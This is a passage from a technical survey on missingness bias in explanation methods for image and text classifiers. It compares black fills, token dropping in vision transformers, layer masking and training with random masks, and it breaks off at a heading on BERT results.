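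Eight colors make 28 pairs. For each pair, Jain and colleagues computed the Jaccard similarity between the top k patches under each color, which is the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in either. They averaged the results over 10,000 images. The explanations for ResNet-50 agreed little more than random ones. Two random sets of 20 patches out of 196 have about two patches in common, a similarity of about 0.05.

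Because these LIME scores were computed from logits, a bias that only added an amount based on how many patches were missing would have left the rankings mostly unchanged. The near-random agreement therefore suggests that the bias depended on which patches were missing, or that it rescaled the logits. Contradictory rankings can't both be right, so someone who computes LIME scores for such a network with a single fill color has little reason to trust them.

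The exact level of agreement is only a rough guide, because it depends on which colors are compared and on LIME's random sampling. These colors are extreme, and rankings from black and dark gray would probably be more alike. LIME also chooses its masks at random, so its rankings can differ even when the color stays the same. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) separates disagreement caused by the seed used to train the model from disagreement caused by the seed used to sample the explanation. The explanation's seed caused more disagreement on two large tables of financial and census data, while the model's seed generally caused more on two smaller tables. A practitioner who compares fill colors should therefore also run LIME twice with the same color and different masks. If those two runs disagree as much as two colors do, the practitioner should first increase the number of samples.

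### Tests that can't tell good explanations from bad ones

Jain and colleagues then ran the top-k ablation test with four sets of scores for each network: its own LIME scores, those of a network with the same design but a different random seed, those of a network with a different design, and random scores. On ResNet-50, all four changed the predictions at about the same rate. On a vision transformer that skipped the removed patches, its own scores worked best, as expected, followed by those of the network with the same design, while the ResNet's scores and random scores had little effect.

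If black patches alone are enough to change ResNet-50's prediction, even perfect LIME scores will look random, so the experiment doesn't show that LIME's actual scores are no better than random. Jain and colleagues explain the result this way, saying that the bias during the test mattered more than the importance of the removed patches. The color comparison is better evidence against the scores, since it doesn't rely on any change in the predicted class.

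The result was similar with superpixels instead of square patches. On ResNet-50, removing random superpixels changed the predictions quickly, and the explanations were harder to tell apart than on the transformer. Removing random superpixels affected the transformer's predictions more than removing random patches had, probably because the superpixels were larger on average. When Jain and colleagues trained a ResNet with half of the patches blacked out, its own explanation did perform better than the others. But the new training changed both the scores and the test, so we can't tell from this which of the two had caused the earlier problem.

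They found the same problem with learned masks, a method from Fong and Vedaldi that searches for a mask directly instead of scoring patches from random samples. In the version that Jain and colleagues built, each of the 196 patches has a weight a_i between 0 and 1. At 1 the patch is untouched, at 0 it is black, and in between it is a blend. For each image, gradient descent adjusts the weights to minimize

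$$0.01\sum_i(1-a_i)+0.2\,R(a)+f_c(\text{blended image}),$$

where f_c is the network's output for the originally predicted class and R(a) penalizes abrupt changes between neighboring patches. The result should be a small, smooth mask that hides what the network needs. On ResNet-50, the learned masks did no better than LIME or random scores in the top-k ablation test.

The test's weakness also applies to learned masks on such a network, and there is a further reason to distrust them. The search favours masks that lower the output with the smallest penalty. If a few black squares can make a photograph look like a crossword puzzle, they may incur a smaller penalty than hiding the object would. The penalty on abrupt changes discourages such patterns but doesn't rule them out.

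Later work shows that the removal rule also affects which explanation method ranks best. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) fills removed areas with content from an image generator, and removes random pixels to estimate how much damage unfamiliar inputs cause by themselves. Its ranking of explanation methods differed substantially from those under standard fills, especially for convolutional networks. For a vision transformer, its results agreed with those from blurring and filling with the average color.

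Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, checked whether such tests reward correct explanations by making eight artificial datasets in which the right answer was known. Each example was a series of 150 random values with a signal, such as a pulse or a wave, added at a random position. The signal was stronger or longer in one class than in the other. The researchers trained two kinds of network and scored the time points with three explanation methods, including occlusion. They then compared a removal test with a direct check of whether the top-ranked time points lay inside the signal.

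The two measures correlated only weakly and often disagreed about which class had the better explanations. Still, part of the difference between classes was real and not an artifact of the removal test, because the methods were better at locating the stronger or longer signal in seven of the eight datasets. The known answer is also imperfect, because it records where the classes differ and not which time points the network used. A network could make correct predictions from part of the signal, and an explanation that showed this accurately would score lower.

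### The influence of the random seed

As outlined in the first section, Hase and colleagues object to unfamiliar inputs because people expect importance scores to reflect what a model has learned from data. But on inputs that never occur in training, the model's output depends largely on the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data, and on the designer's choices, such as the architecture and training settings. Hase and colleagues call explanations shaped by such factors "socially misaligned", Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that convey a different kind of information than people think they do.

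Suppose the single-word sentiment classifier from the first section gives "good" a 0.95 probability of being positive, "fine" 0.80, and "gross" a 0.95 probability of being negative. A word's score is the drop in the predicted class's probability when the mask token replaces the word. The mask token is then the whole input, so every score depends on the model's output for that token.

| Probability that the mask token is positive | Score of "good" | Score of "fine" | Score of "gross" |
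|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (one seed) | 0.05 | −0.10 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 (another seed) | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 (learned from balanced data) | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

With the first seed, "gross" seems to matter far more than "good", and with the second seed the reverse seems true, although the model treats all three words identically in both cases. "Good" always leads "fine" by 0.15, because both scores subtract the same number. An arbitrary output can therefore change the size and sign of scores and the comparison between classes, but changing the order of features within one input requires bias that varies between them or a nonlinear output. The last row shows what a model would output if it had learned what the token means. With no evidence left, its output should reflect how common each class is.

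The argument applies better to a mask token the model has never seen than to black patches. ResNet-50 drifted toward "crossword puzzle" and "maze", and several other convolutional networks behaved similarly. If the random seed had determined their responses, the networks should have drifted in different directions. They had probably learned to associate grids of black squares with crosswords from real photographs. Their responses were therefore not arbitrary, but they still didn't show what the networks had learned about flatworms or dogs. The expectation that Hase and colleagues describe fails whether the responses come from the seed or from what the networks learned about crosswords.

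Seeds also affect explanations even without masking. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained groups of 100 networks that differed only in their starting weights, only in the order of the training data, or only in dropout, the random switching-off of units during training. For pairs of similarly accurate networks that predicted the same class for the same input, they measured how many top-ranked features the networks shared. On three tabular datasets, the overlap was generally lowest when the starting weights differed, but on two image datasets, the source of randomness made less difference.

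The pattern was similar for all four explanation methods. Two of them, plain gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, work from the complete input, so unfamiliar inputs can't explain it. The designer's choices also affect importance scores on familiar inputs. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that tree-based and linear models can classify the same person identically while attributing the decision to different features.

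Such differences may be legitimate. Two networks can learn to rely on different columns of a table, and accurate explanations of them should then differ. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that networks are sensitive to the seed on familiar inputs as well, so their claim has to be that the seed matters more when the training data provide no guidance. One could check this for a particular model by training it with several seeds and comparing how much the outputs vary on complete and on masked inputs. If the outputs are similar on complete inputs but vary widely on masked ones, much of the variation in the importance scores comes from responses that the training data never shaped.

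Hase and colleagues' argument concerns what people take a score to mean, so it is compatible with their own point from the first section that, for one fixed model, the replacement undoubtedly caused the confidence drop. Blacking out irrelevant patches did change the brain-scan classifier's answer to "healthy". An engineer could use the scores to learn how the classifier would respond to a scanner fault that leaves black squares in the image, but a doctor who read them as a map of the evidence for a tumor would be misled.

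The argument depends on an assumption about what people expect, which Hase and colleagues argue for but do not measure. But the doctor's reading matches the usual description of these methods, so anyone who publishes scores that mean something else should say so. Hase and colleagues prefer to train the model on masked inputs so that it learns its responses to them from data, although they say they can't guarantee that this removes the influence of the seed. Even if it does, scores from a model trained this way may not describe the model that people wanted explained.

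## Dropping patches in a vision transformer

A vision transformer can process an image with patches left out, so the gaps don't need a fill color. Jain and colleagues proposed this as a way to avoid missingness bias, and their ImageNet tests supported it. Later experiments on other datasets showed that a transformer's outputs can still be badly wrong when many patches are missing.

### The forward pass

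A standard vision transformer classifies a color image of 224×224 pixels as follows:

1. It cuts the image into a 14×14 grid of patches, 196 in all, each 16×16 pixels.
2. It multiplies the 768 color values of each patch by a learned matrix to produce a vector, the patch's token.
3. It adds a position encoding to each token, a vector that marks the patch's place in the grid.
4. It adds a class token, which belongs to no patch and gathers information for the prediction.
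5. It passes the tokens through a stack of layers. In each layer, self-attention mixes information between tokens, and a small network then processes each token separately.
6. It computes the class scores from the class token.

Token dropping deletes the chosen tokens after step 3, so the remaining tokens keep their original position encodings. If someone deleted 98 scattered patches and then numbered the rest, the model would process the remaining patches as if they filled the top half of the image.

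In self-attention, token i gives each token j a score s_ij for how relevant j is to i. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the output for i is a weighted average of the tokens' value vectors u_j:

$$\text{output}_i=\sum_j w_{ij}\,u_j,\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}.$$

A deleted token is missing from both sums. Tokens influence one another only through attention, so the content of a deleted patch can't affect the prediction. Painting the patch black also hides its content but leaves a black token in the set, which the other tokens can attend to.

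Dropping patches also saves computation. Dropping half of them leaves 99 tokens instead of 197, so the model computes about a quarter as many attention scores. In *Explaining through Transformer Input Sampling*, Englebert, Stassin and colleagues built an explanation method that takes advantage of this saving. It runs the transformer on 1,024 different selections of 98 patches and scores each patch by the average output of the selections that include it.

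### Blocking attention instead of deleting tokens

Software usually processes images in batches, and every image in a batch must have the same number of tokens. If three masked images keep 60, 98 and 150 patches, one can add dummy tokens to the two shorter sets and block all attention to them, as Jain and colleagues did. In *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) more simply kept all the tokens of every image and blocked attention to those from removed patches.

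To block a token, one replaces its score with a very large negative number before the softmax. Since e raised to such a number is zero, the token disappears from the top and the bottom of the fraction, exactly as if someone had deleted it. Suppose that a token attends to three patches, A, B and C, and that C is the one to remove:

| Patch | e to the power of its score | Weight with all patches | C deleted, or blocked before the softmax | C set to zero after the softmax |
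|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.250 | 0.667 | 0.250 |
| B | 1 | 0.125 | 0.333 | 0.125 |
| C | 5 | 0.625 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.375 |

Setting C's weight to zero after the softmax is a mistake for two reasons. First, the remaining weights add up to only 0.375, so the output is too small and counts for too little when the layer adds it to the token's previous vector. Second, the output still depends on what the removed patch contains. If C's entry in the second column were 1 instead of 5, the remaining weights would add up to 0.75. Dividing the remaining weights by their sum fixes both problems. The mistake is easy to make because, as Covert, Kim and Lee note, software for vision transformers often applies dropout at this point.

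Blocking attention to the removed tokens is equivalent to deleting them only if it happens in every layer. The model still processes these tokens, but the results don't affect any other token. Some transformers average the final tokens instead of using a class token, and this average must leave out the removed ones. One can check an implementation by filling the removed patches with random noise and running the model again. The output should stay the same, apart from rounding.

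### Features that don't match the patches

A token is either present or absent, so a transformer can't drop part of a patch. When a feature covers only part of a patch, Jain and colleagues drop the whole token, which removes more of the image than intended. For example, a 14×14-pixel region that covers a point where four patches meet overlaps all four, so dropping it removes 1,024 pixels instead of 196. The excess is smaller when many regions are missing, because neighboring regions share patches.

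Superpixels have irregular outlines, so most of them share patches with their neighbors. A shared patch remains only if both superpixels do. Removing one superpixel therefore also removes the edges of its neighbors, and its importance score includes some of their evidence. Assigning each patch to the superpixel that covers most of it would avoid the overlap but make the outlines rougher.

Some explanation methods, such as the learned masks in the previous section, need masks with fractional values. Token dropping either keeps a patch or removes it, so a small change in a patch's weight has no effect and gradient descent has no gradient to use. Jain and colleagues could therefore test learned masks only on ResNet-50.

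Methods that only need to rank patches can round their masks. Englebert and colleagues group the transformer's internal values into 1,024 clusters to get continuous maps. In each map, they keep the 98 patches with the highest values and drop the rest.

### Evidence that dropping works

Jain and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size (22 million parameters against 26 million). They trained both on ImageNet with the same simple augmentation. They blacked out patches for the ResNet and dropped tokens for the transformer, then ran the three tests from the second section:

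- **Class frequencies.** With a random half of the patches gone, ViT-S still spread its predictions almost evenly over the classes.
- **Flipped predictions.** ViT-S kept its original prediction on most images even when large parts were missing, whether the patches went in random order, most salient first or least salient first.
- **Similarity.** When its prediction did change, the new class was usually related to the old one. The flatworm that ResNet-50 called a crossword puzzle remained a flatworm or became a sea slug.

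The smaller ViT-T gave similar results against ResNet-18, and so did ViT-S with superpixels and with other patch sizes.

This comparison changes both the network and the removal rule, so Jain and colleagues also tested ViT-S with black patches. It did far better than ResNet-50 on all three measures, and dropping tokens instead improved the results further. A good part of the advantage over ResNet-50 therefore comes from the transformer itself, and the rest comes from dropping tokens.

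Jain and colleagues also trained a second ViT-S with a random half of the patches missing from every training image. As patches were removed, it kept its predictions for about as long as the original model did, which suggests that ordinary training had already prepared the transformer for missing patches. The same change in training made a large difference to ResNet-50. They concluded that vision transformers don't need retraining and that the original model can be explained directly.

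Their LIME explanations of ViT-S were identical for all eight fill colors, but this result is weaker than it sounds. Dropping patches uses no fill color, so the explanations had to be identical, and they could still be wrong.

Other papers treat this conclusion as a general fact. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) states that discarding tokens entirely does not cause missingness bias. *Identifying Critical Tokens for Accurate Predictions in Transformer-based Medical Imaging Models* (2025) relies on the same idea. Its method drops the token whose removal lowers the model's confidence most, then the next, until the prediction changes. The paper treats the resulting list of tokens as free of the bias.

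### Evidence that bias remains

Covert, Kim and Lee tested ViT-Base, a larger transformer, on three datasets: ImageNette, which has ten of the ImageNet classes; MURA, a set of bone and joint X-rays labeled normal or abnormal; and Oxford-IIIT Pets, with 37 classes. They removed random patches in seven ways. Five used the original classifier as it was:

- blocking attention before the softmax
- blocking it after the softmax
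- setting the patch's pixels to zero
- setting its token to zero
- replacing the patch with a random one from the dataset

For the other two, they fine-tuned a copy of the classifier to reproduce the original's full-image predictions from masked images, once with blocked attention and once with zeroed pixels.

They measured the KL divergence between the original model's prediction for the complete image and the prediction for the masked one. Most of the seven methods did well with fewer than 25% of the patches missing. Beyond that, the outputs of all the methods without fine-tuning, including those with blocked attention, drifted away from the full-image predictions. The two masked copies did best at every removal rate, and about equally well. The accuracy results were similar.

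Lost information alone could make the divergence rise, but the comparison with the masked copies does show a bias. Let v(S) and the benchmark m(S) from the first section now stand for the probabilities of all the classes. Averaging over all complete images that share the remaining patches gives

$$\text{average } D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(v(D)\,\|\,v(S)\bigr)=\underbrace{\text{average } D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(v(D)\,\|\,m(S)\bigr)}_{\text{lost information}}+\underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(m(S)\,\|\,v(S)\bigr)}_{\text{effect of the removal rule}}.$$

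Suppose two X-rays are equally common and look the same in the remaining patches. The original model gives one a 0.9 probability of being abnormal and the other 0.3, so the correct output for the masked image is 0.6. Even this output has an average divergence of 0.21 nats from the original predictions. If the model outputs 0.2 instead, the average divergence is 0.59, and the additional 0.38 is error from the removal rule.

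The lost-information term depends only on the original model's outputs for complete images, so it is the same for all seven methods. So when a masked copy has a lower divergence than the original model with blocked attention, the whole difference is error in the original model's outputs on masked images. The original model's total error may be larger than this difference, since the masked copy also has some error.

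Sridhar and colleagues also found that attention masking did little for medical images. They used ViT-B16, another transformer of the ViT-Base size, and measured the divergence between class frequencies on masked and clean images, averaged over removal rates from zero to 15 out of 16 patches. Compared with black patches, attention masking lowered the divergence from 0.170 to 0.150 on chest X-rays and from 0.187 to 0.154 on images of breast tissue. On brain scans, it raised the divergence from 0.118 to 0.140. Lost information can also shift class frequencies, but fine-tuning on masked images lowered the chest X-ray divergence to 0.027, so most of that shift was avoidable.

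### Possible reasons for the disagreement

Jain and colleagues looked only at the predicted class. If a model's probability for "abnormal" falls from 0.95 to 0.55, the prediction stays the same, but the KL divergence is 0.41 nats. LIME and SHAP use probabilities or logits, so such errors affect their scores. But the choice of measure can't be the whole explanation, because Covert, Kim and Lee also saw the difference when they measured accuracy, and Sridhar and colleagues counted predicted classes, as Jain and colleagues had.

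The results largely agree at removal rates below 25%. But LIME removes far more than that, and about three quarters of the weight in a Shapley value falls on comparisons with more than 25% of the features missing. Jain and colleagues also tested high removal rates, so the rate doesn't explain their results on ImageNet.

Most ImageNet photographs show one large object that can be recognized from many of its parts. Covert, Kim and Lee say this is why ImageNette was affected least in their experiment. In an X-ray, however, the evidence may be one small fracture, and an image is classed as normal only if it shows no abnormality.

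This suggests a kind of bias that dropping patches can't remove. A classifier trained on complete brain scans learns that a scan without signs of a tumor is healthy, so if the patches with the tumor are missing, it confidently predicts "healthy". It should be uncertain, because the missing part could contain a tumor. But it never had to learn to distinguish "no tumor" from "no tumor in the visible part", and dropping patches doesn't teach it to. Nobody in this dispute tested this explanation directly. It fits the drift toward "healthy", but it can't be the only cause, because the drift also occurred when the center of the scan stayed visible.

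*Visual-Word Tokenizer* (2024) gives further evidence that the effects depend on the data. It dropped random tokens without fine-tuning and measured accuracy on the subgroup of images where the model did worst. This accuracy fell noticeably on Waterbirds and MetaShift, where the background is a misleading clue to the label, but not on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. Lost information could also explain the fall, if the dropped patches contained the object and left only the background.

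Jain and colleagues trained ViT-S on all of ImageNet, which has over a million images. Covert, Kim and Lee trained their classifiers on much smaller datasets: 9,469 images for ImageNette, 33,071 for MURA and 5,879 for Pets. Models trained on small datasets may respond less reliably to partial images. However, Jain and colleagues also fine-tuned ViT-S on CIFAR-10, and it kept its predictions when large parts of the image were missing, which is evidence against this.

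The retrained models also had different training objectives. Jain and colleagues trained their second ViT-S to predict labels with exactly half of the patches missing. Covert, Kim and Lee trained their masked copies to match the original model's outputs at every removal rate, and their test measures that same match. A masked copy is therefore better suited to revealing small errors in the original.

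Sridhar and colleagues say it is not known how the bias depends on the diversity of the dataset and the design of the model. One could test this by training a copy of Jain and colleagues' ViT-S with masking and measuring the KL divergence on ImageNet. If the divergence were small there but large on X-rays for the same type of transformer, the data would be the likely cause.

The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Dropping tokens removes any dependence on the fill color, and on ImageNet photographs it seems to leave little bias in the predicted classes. But it doesn't guarantee correct probabilities, and the evidence from medical images is strong enough that transformers still need the tests in the second section.

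### Newer transformers

Many current vision transformers learn from unlabeled images or from images with captions, and a simple classifier on top is trained later. Their pretraining affects how they respond to missing patches. *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (2025) removed tokens from four models on 5,000 ImageNet images and measured the area under the accuracy curve, where a higher value means that accuracy held up better:

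| Order of removal | Ordinary ViT | CLIP | DINO | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| From the center | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.70 |

CLIP learned from captioned images, and the two DINO models learned from images alone. Objects tend to be near the center, so removing central patches should do more damage than removing random ones, and it did in all four models. ResNet-50 showed the opposite pattern with black squares, the clearest warning sign in the second section. The experiment removed patches by setting columns of the attention matrix to zero. Unless the remaining weights are rescaled, this has the same flaw as masking after the softmax, so dropping the patches properly might give better results.

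*Analyzing Local Representations of Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (2024) describes how masked autoencoders are pretrained with a large random share of each image hidden, so the encoder processes only the visible patches. This may prepare them for token dropping. However, *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021), which introduced them, fine-tunes the whole model before measuring its accuracy. If that fine-tuning uses only complete images, the model may lose some of its ability to handle missing patches, as Madsen and colleagues suspect happens to RoBERTa with mask tokens.

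Training a model with missing tokens also doesn't prepare it for patches whose pixels have been painted over. *Evaluating The Robustness of Self-Supervised Representations to Background/Foreground Removal* (2023) masked the pixels of the foreground or the background. A masked autoencoder's representations of the original and masked images formed separate groups, while those from DINOv2 and a supervised model mixed much more.

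Wyatt, Willoughby and colleagues (2026) report the most recent test in *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token*. They divided each ImageNet validation image into 441 patches and kept a random 10%, in contiguous blocks, repeating this 1,000 times per image. They measured a patch's importance as the average probability of the predicted class when the patch was kept, minus the average when it was removed. They removed tokens either at the input or after several layers. The table shows six of their eight models.

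| Model | Prediction unchanged, tokens removed halfway through | Importance outside the object, tokens removed at the input |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 52% | 0.31 |
| DeiT | 50% | 0.36 |
| LingBot-Vision | 46% | 0.31 |
| EVA-02 | 43% | 0.35 |
| TIPSv2 | 37% | 0.32 |
| SigLIP 2 | 9% | 0.94 |

The last column is 1 if importance is spread evenly over the image and lower if it is concentrated on the object. Many changed predictions are legitimate, since a block that covers 10% of an image may miss the object completely. Wyatt and colleagues chose blocks because scattered patches generally changed the predictions too little to be useful. This small effect supports Jain and colleagues' results on ImageNet.

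SigLIP 2 is the exception. Wyatt and colleagues trace its failure to "sink" tokens, which have unusually large values and hold information about the whole image. In most transformers, the class token or other extra tokens can act as sinks, and patch dropping leaves those in place. SigLIP 2 has no extra tokens, so its sinks form on ordinary patches, often in the background, and random removal destroys them.

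Two interventions support this account. When the researchers removed DINOv3's extra tokens halfway through the network, the share of unchanged predictions fell from 49% to 4%. When they protected SigLIP 2's five largest tokens at the same depth, the share rose from 9% to 37%, while protecting five random tokens raised it only to 12%.

This probably doesn't explain the earlier dispute, because the standard ViT design includes a class token, but it matters for vision-language models, many of which, including PaliGemma and LLaVA-OneVision, use SigLIP encoders. Protecting the sinks is not a simple fix for explanations. At the input, no token holds information about the whole image yet, so there is nothing to protect. Dropping patches halfway through the network doesn't fully remove their information, because the remaining tokens have already absorbed some of it.

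None of the eight models is a windowed transformer, and tests of token dropping on windowed transformers are hard to find. These models, such as Swin, compute attention within small squares of the patch grid and merge neighboring patches between stages. Deleting tokens leaves gaps in the squares. One can instead keep the tokens and block attention to them, but merging would still combine them with their neighbors, so their content could reach the output. Jain and colleagues' results therefore don't carry over to windowed transformers.

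### Layer masking for convolutional networks

Convolutional networks can't skip a patch, but Balasubramanian and Feizi designed layer masking to come as close as possible without retraining. The network carries a mask along with the image, with 1 for positions that remain and 0 for removed ones. Each layer with a filter then works as follows:

1. Set the removed positions to zero.
2. Fill each removed position at the edge of the gap with the average of its remaining neighbors. Count the filled positions as present and repeat, until the filled border is as wide as the filter.
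3. Apply the filter.
4. Update the mask. An output position counts as present if the filter covered at least one position that was present before.

If a removed position has three remaining neighbors with values of 2, 4 and 6, it gets their average, 4. Without this padding, the jump from the image to zero would look like a real edge, and edge-detecting filters would respond strongly to it. Near the end, the network normally averages its values over all positions, but layer masking averages only over those still present.

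The rule in step 4 keeps the visible part of the image from shrinking at every layer, but it makes the gaps shrink. ResNet-50's first layer has 7×7 filters and halves the resolution, so a single missing patch of 16×16 pixels should become a gap of 8×8 positions, but the rule leaves 5×5. After the next layer, the gap should be 4×4, but only one position is left. The network processes the rest of the gap as ordinary image, with values that come from the surroundings. The removed pixels have no influence, but for small, scattered gaps, the method resembles filling them with a smooth continuation of the picture. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow the shrinking because a position must be present in both to count as present.

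With layer masking, ResNet-50 stayed above 70% accuracy on ImageNet with up to half of the image removed in random 16×16 patches. To find out which parts of the method mattered, Balasubramanian and Feizi compared versions of it by their accuracy averaged over all removal rates, orders and types of region. The full method reached 0.560, compared with 0.388 for black fill and 0.440 for gray. Padding with zeros instead of neighboring values lowered the average to 0.450. Masking just the first two residual blocks (groups of layers) gave 0.510, so most of the benefit comes from the early part of the network.

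They also used layer masking inside LIME, on 512 images. For 16×16 patches, the results were:

| Removal rule used by LIME | Accuracy after removing the top 20 patches (lower is better) | Match with the object's outline (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.701 | 0.020 |
| Gray | 0.609 | 0.078 |
| Layer masking | 0.334 | 0.250 |

The accuracy column is good evidence for layer masking. The test always painted the top patches gray, which should have favored the explanations computed with gray fill. The explanations from layer masking still did much better. The match with the object's outline is weaker evidence, because a network may use the background.

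Layer masking works on single pixels, so unlike token dropping, it can follow an object's outline exactly. But it requires access to every layer, and each type of layer needs its own masked version. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that DeiT transformers were still more robust than a ResNet-50 with layer masking.

Layer masking is also not always the best choice for a convolutional network. For classes such as pizza and crate, a ResNet-50 whose training images included gray areas was more accurate with gray fill than with layer masking when parts of the object remained visible.

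## Training a classifier with random masks

Training with random masks teaches a classifier what to predict when part of an input is missing. The classifier trains on inputs with random features removed, paired with the correct labels, so the masked inputs that an explanation method later produces resemble its training data. Dropping patches and layer masking keep removed content out of a network's computations, but they don't teach the network to predict from what remains.

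### The procedure

Hase and colleagues proposed a version for text classifiers. A text is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and training repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of complete texts with their labels.
2. For each text, pick a share at random: 5%, 10%, 20% or 50%.
3. Keep that share of the tokens, chosen at random, and apply the removal rule to the others.
4. Add the masked text to the batch with the same label as the complete one. The batch is now twice as large.
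5. Update the model on the whole batch in the usual way.

Hase and colleagues used random masks that remove most of the text. Masks from real explanations would match later use more closely, but explaining one prediction can take thousands of runs of the model, which is too slow to repeat for every training example.

They call the method counterfactual training. *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and van Deursen, 2026) uses the same name for a different method, which trains a model on examples of how an input would have to change to get a different prediction.

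Vafa, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, arrived at random-mask training independently. They found that next-word prediction models like GPT-2 predict poorly when words are missing from the preceding text. They therefore combined ordinary training with word dropout, which removes random words. Hase and colleagues consider this approach equivalent to their own method with blocked attention as the removal rule.

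### Why the same label is correct

A masked text can keep its original label even when the mask removes the evidence for that label. If a negative review loses the word "terrible", the remaining words may be neutral, yet the model is still trained to call them negative. But the same neutral words also remain from positive reviews, so the model is trained on both labels and has to balance them.

Log loss, the usual training objective, teaches the model to match how often each label occurs among inputs with the same remaining words. The loss on one input is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct label. Suppose that 70% of the reviews that share certain remaining words are positive. If the model gives "positive" a probability of q, its average loss on these reviews is −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q). That is 0.69 for q = 0.5, 0.61 for q = 0.7 and 0.93 for q = 0.95, and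 the minimum is at exactly q = 0.7.

The general argument is the same. Let q(y | x_S, S) be the model's output for label y when the features in S remain. For a given mask and given remaining features, the average loss is

$$-\sum_y p(y\,|\,x_S,S)\ln q(y\,|\,x_S,S)=H(p)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q).$$

The entropy H(p) doesn't depend on the model, and the divergence is zero only if q equals p. The best possible model therefore outputs p(y | x_S, S) for every mask that occurs in training. The S after the comma is there because the choice of mask could itself be informative. If one draws the masks independently of the input and the label, it isn't, and

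$$p(y\,|\,x_S,S)=p(y\,|\,x_S).$$

Covert, Kim and Lee prove this for random masks, and *cc-Shapley* (2026) restates the underlying result for a model trained on one fixed set of features.

Such a model has no missingness bias. For a complete input, it outputs p(y | x). The average of p(y | x) over all complete inputs that share the features x_S is p(y | x_S), which is also the model's output for the masked input. In the notation of the first section, v(S) = m(S) for every S.

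However, this m(S) belongs to the newly trained model. In the previous section's example, two equally common X-rays look the same in the remaining patches. The original model gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 of being abnormal, so its benchmark m(S) was the average, 0.6. If 80% of X-rays like the first and 20% of those like the second are abnormal, the target for random-mask training is 0.5. The two targets agree only when the original model's probabilities are correct.

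The derivation also assumes that the model can distinguish a removed feature from one that is present. With black fill, it often can't, because a removed patch looks the same as a patch that was already black. The best output is then a compromise between the two cases. Deleting words causes a similar problem, because "not good" without "not" is identical to a complete review that reads "good". A mask token avoids this problem. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026) also avoids it, by giving the model a list of the features present as an extra input.

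### Masks that depend on the label

Bayes' rule shows what happens when the masks are not independent of the label:

$$p(y\,|\,x_S,S)=p(y\,|\,x_S)\cdot\frac{p(S\,|\,x_S,y)}{p(S\,|\,x_S)}.$$

The fraction is 1 if the mask is equally likely for every label, given the remaining features. Otherwise the mask carries information about the label, which is called mask leakage.

Suppose half of a set of brain scans show a tumor, and someone prepares training masks by covering the left half of 90% of the tumor scans and 10% of the healthy ones. The other scans have their right half covered. If the visible half of a scan gives no information about the diagnosis, the correct output is a tumor probability of 0.5. But 90% of the training scans with the left half covered show a tumor, so the best model under log loss outputs 0.9 for them. If LIME later covered the left half of scans at random, the model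 would still output 0.9.

A mask can leak the label even if nobody looked at the labels when making it. If someone always removes the brightest region, the mask will cover the tumor in one scan and a piece of skull in another, and its position will help distinguish the two scans. Masks that the model learns to choose have the same problem. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (2025) trains a classifier to select a small set of features and to make the same prediction from that set alone, so the derivation doesn't cover it. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) shows that methods that learn to select features can encode the prediction in the selection. The same danger arises when researchers retrain a classifier on masks chosen by an explanation.

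### Choosing the training masks

The derivation applies only to masks that occur in training, so the training masks should use the same removal rule as the explanation method and cover the same removal rates.

The simplest scheme removes each feature with probability ½, but most of the resulting masks remove close to half of the features. In an image of 196 patches, about 95% of masks remove between 43% and 57% of the patches. Vafa and colleagues noticed that random sets of words also clustered around half the words, and changed their sampling to get sets of varying sizes.

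A better scheme first draws a rate u evenly between 0 and 1 and then removes each of the d features with probability u. The chance of removing exactly k features is

$$\int_0^1\binom{d}{k}u^k(1-u)^{d-k}\,du=\frac{1}{d+1},$$

so every number of missing features is equally likely. This suits Shapley values, which give every set size the same total weight, and LIME for text, which by default draws the number of removed words evenly. The four shares of Hase and colleagues suit LIME less well. About half of LIME's samples keep more than 50% of the words, a range in which their models saw only complete texts.

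The shape of the mask matters as well as its size. There are more than 10⁴⁶ ways to remove 49 of 196 patches, and only 64 of them remove a solid 7×7 block, so random masking will in practice never produce such a block during training. Tests that remove the top-ranked patches often remove something close to a solid block. Balasubramanian and Feizi showed that an ordinary ResNet-50 responds very differently to scattered squares and to a single block. Anyone who plans to remove whole regions should therefore include some contiguous masks in training. This is less of a concern for text, because Madsen and colleagues trained on random masks and found that texts masked in the order of an explanation still generally passed the MaSF test.

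One can train a classifier with masks from scratch or add them during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning takes much less compute. It also needs less data, since the model only has to learn how the missing words affect one task. Some language models already have a mask token from their original training. Left-to-right models lack one, but Madsen and colleagues suggest teaching it to them in an additional round of training. They also suggest that an instruction-following model may handle masks correctly if the prompt explains that a marker stands for redacted text.

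### Results for BERT

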